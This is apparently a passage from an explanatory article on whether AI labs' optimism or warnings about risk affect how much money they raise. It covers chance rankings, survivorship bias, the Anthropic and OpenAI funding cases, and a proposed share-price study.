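If optimism had no effect on funding, the more optimistic of two labs would still raise more money half the time. With five labs, the rankings by optimism and by funding would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times. But to use this as a test, someone would first have to measure the labs' optimism, and the labs would have to be independent of one another, which they are not.

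Survivorship bias is also a problem, because it is easy to leave companies like Inflection AI out of a comparison. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from backers including Microsoft and Nvidia, and lost most of its staff to Microsoft within a year.

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim, however. Anthropic's share sale shows that a lab can warn of human extinction and still raise a record sum, while OpenAI's unfinished round shows that even a famous lab cannot always raise the amount it wants at the price it wants. Neither case shows how much an average lab would gain or lose by being more optimistic.

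Better evidence may come after OpenAI lists its shares, which it plans to do in the first half of 2027, according to Faisal. If one of the two labs then announced a delay, researchers could compare the two share prices that day to remove the effect of general AI news. They would still need many such announcements to separate investors' response to delay from their response to other news about each company.
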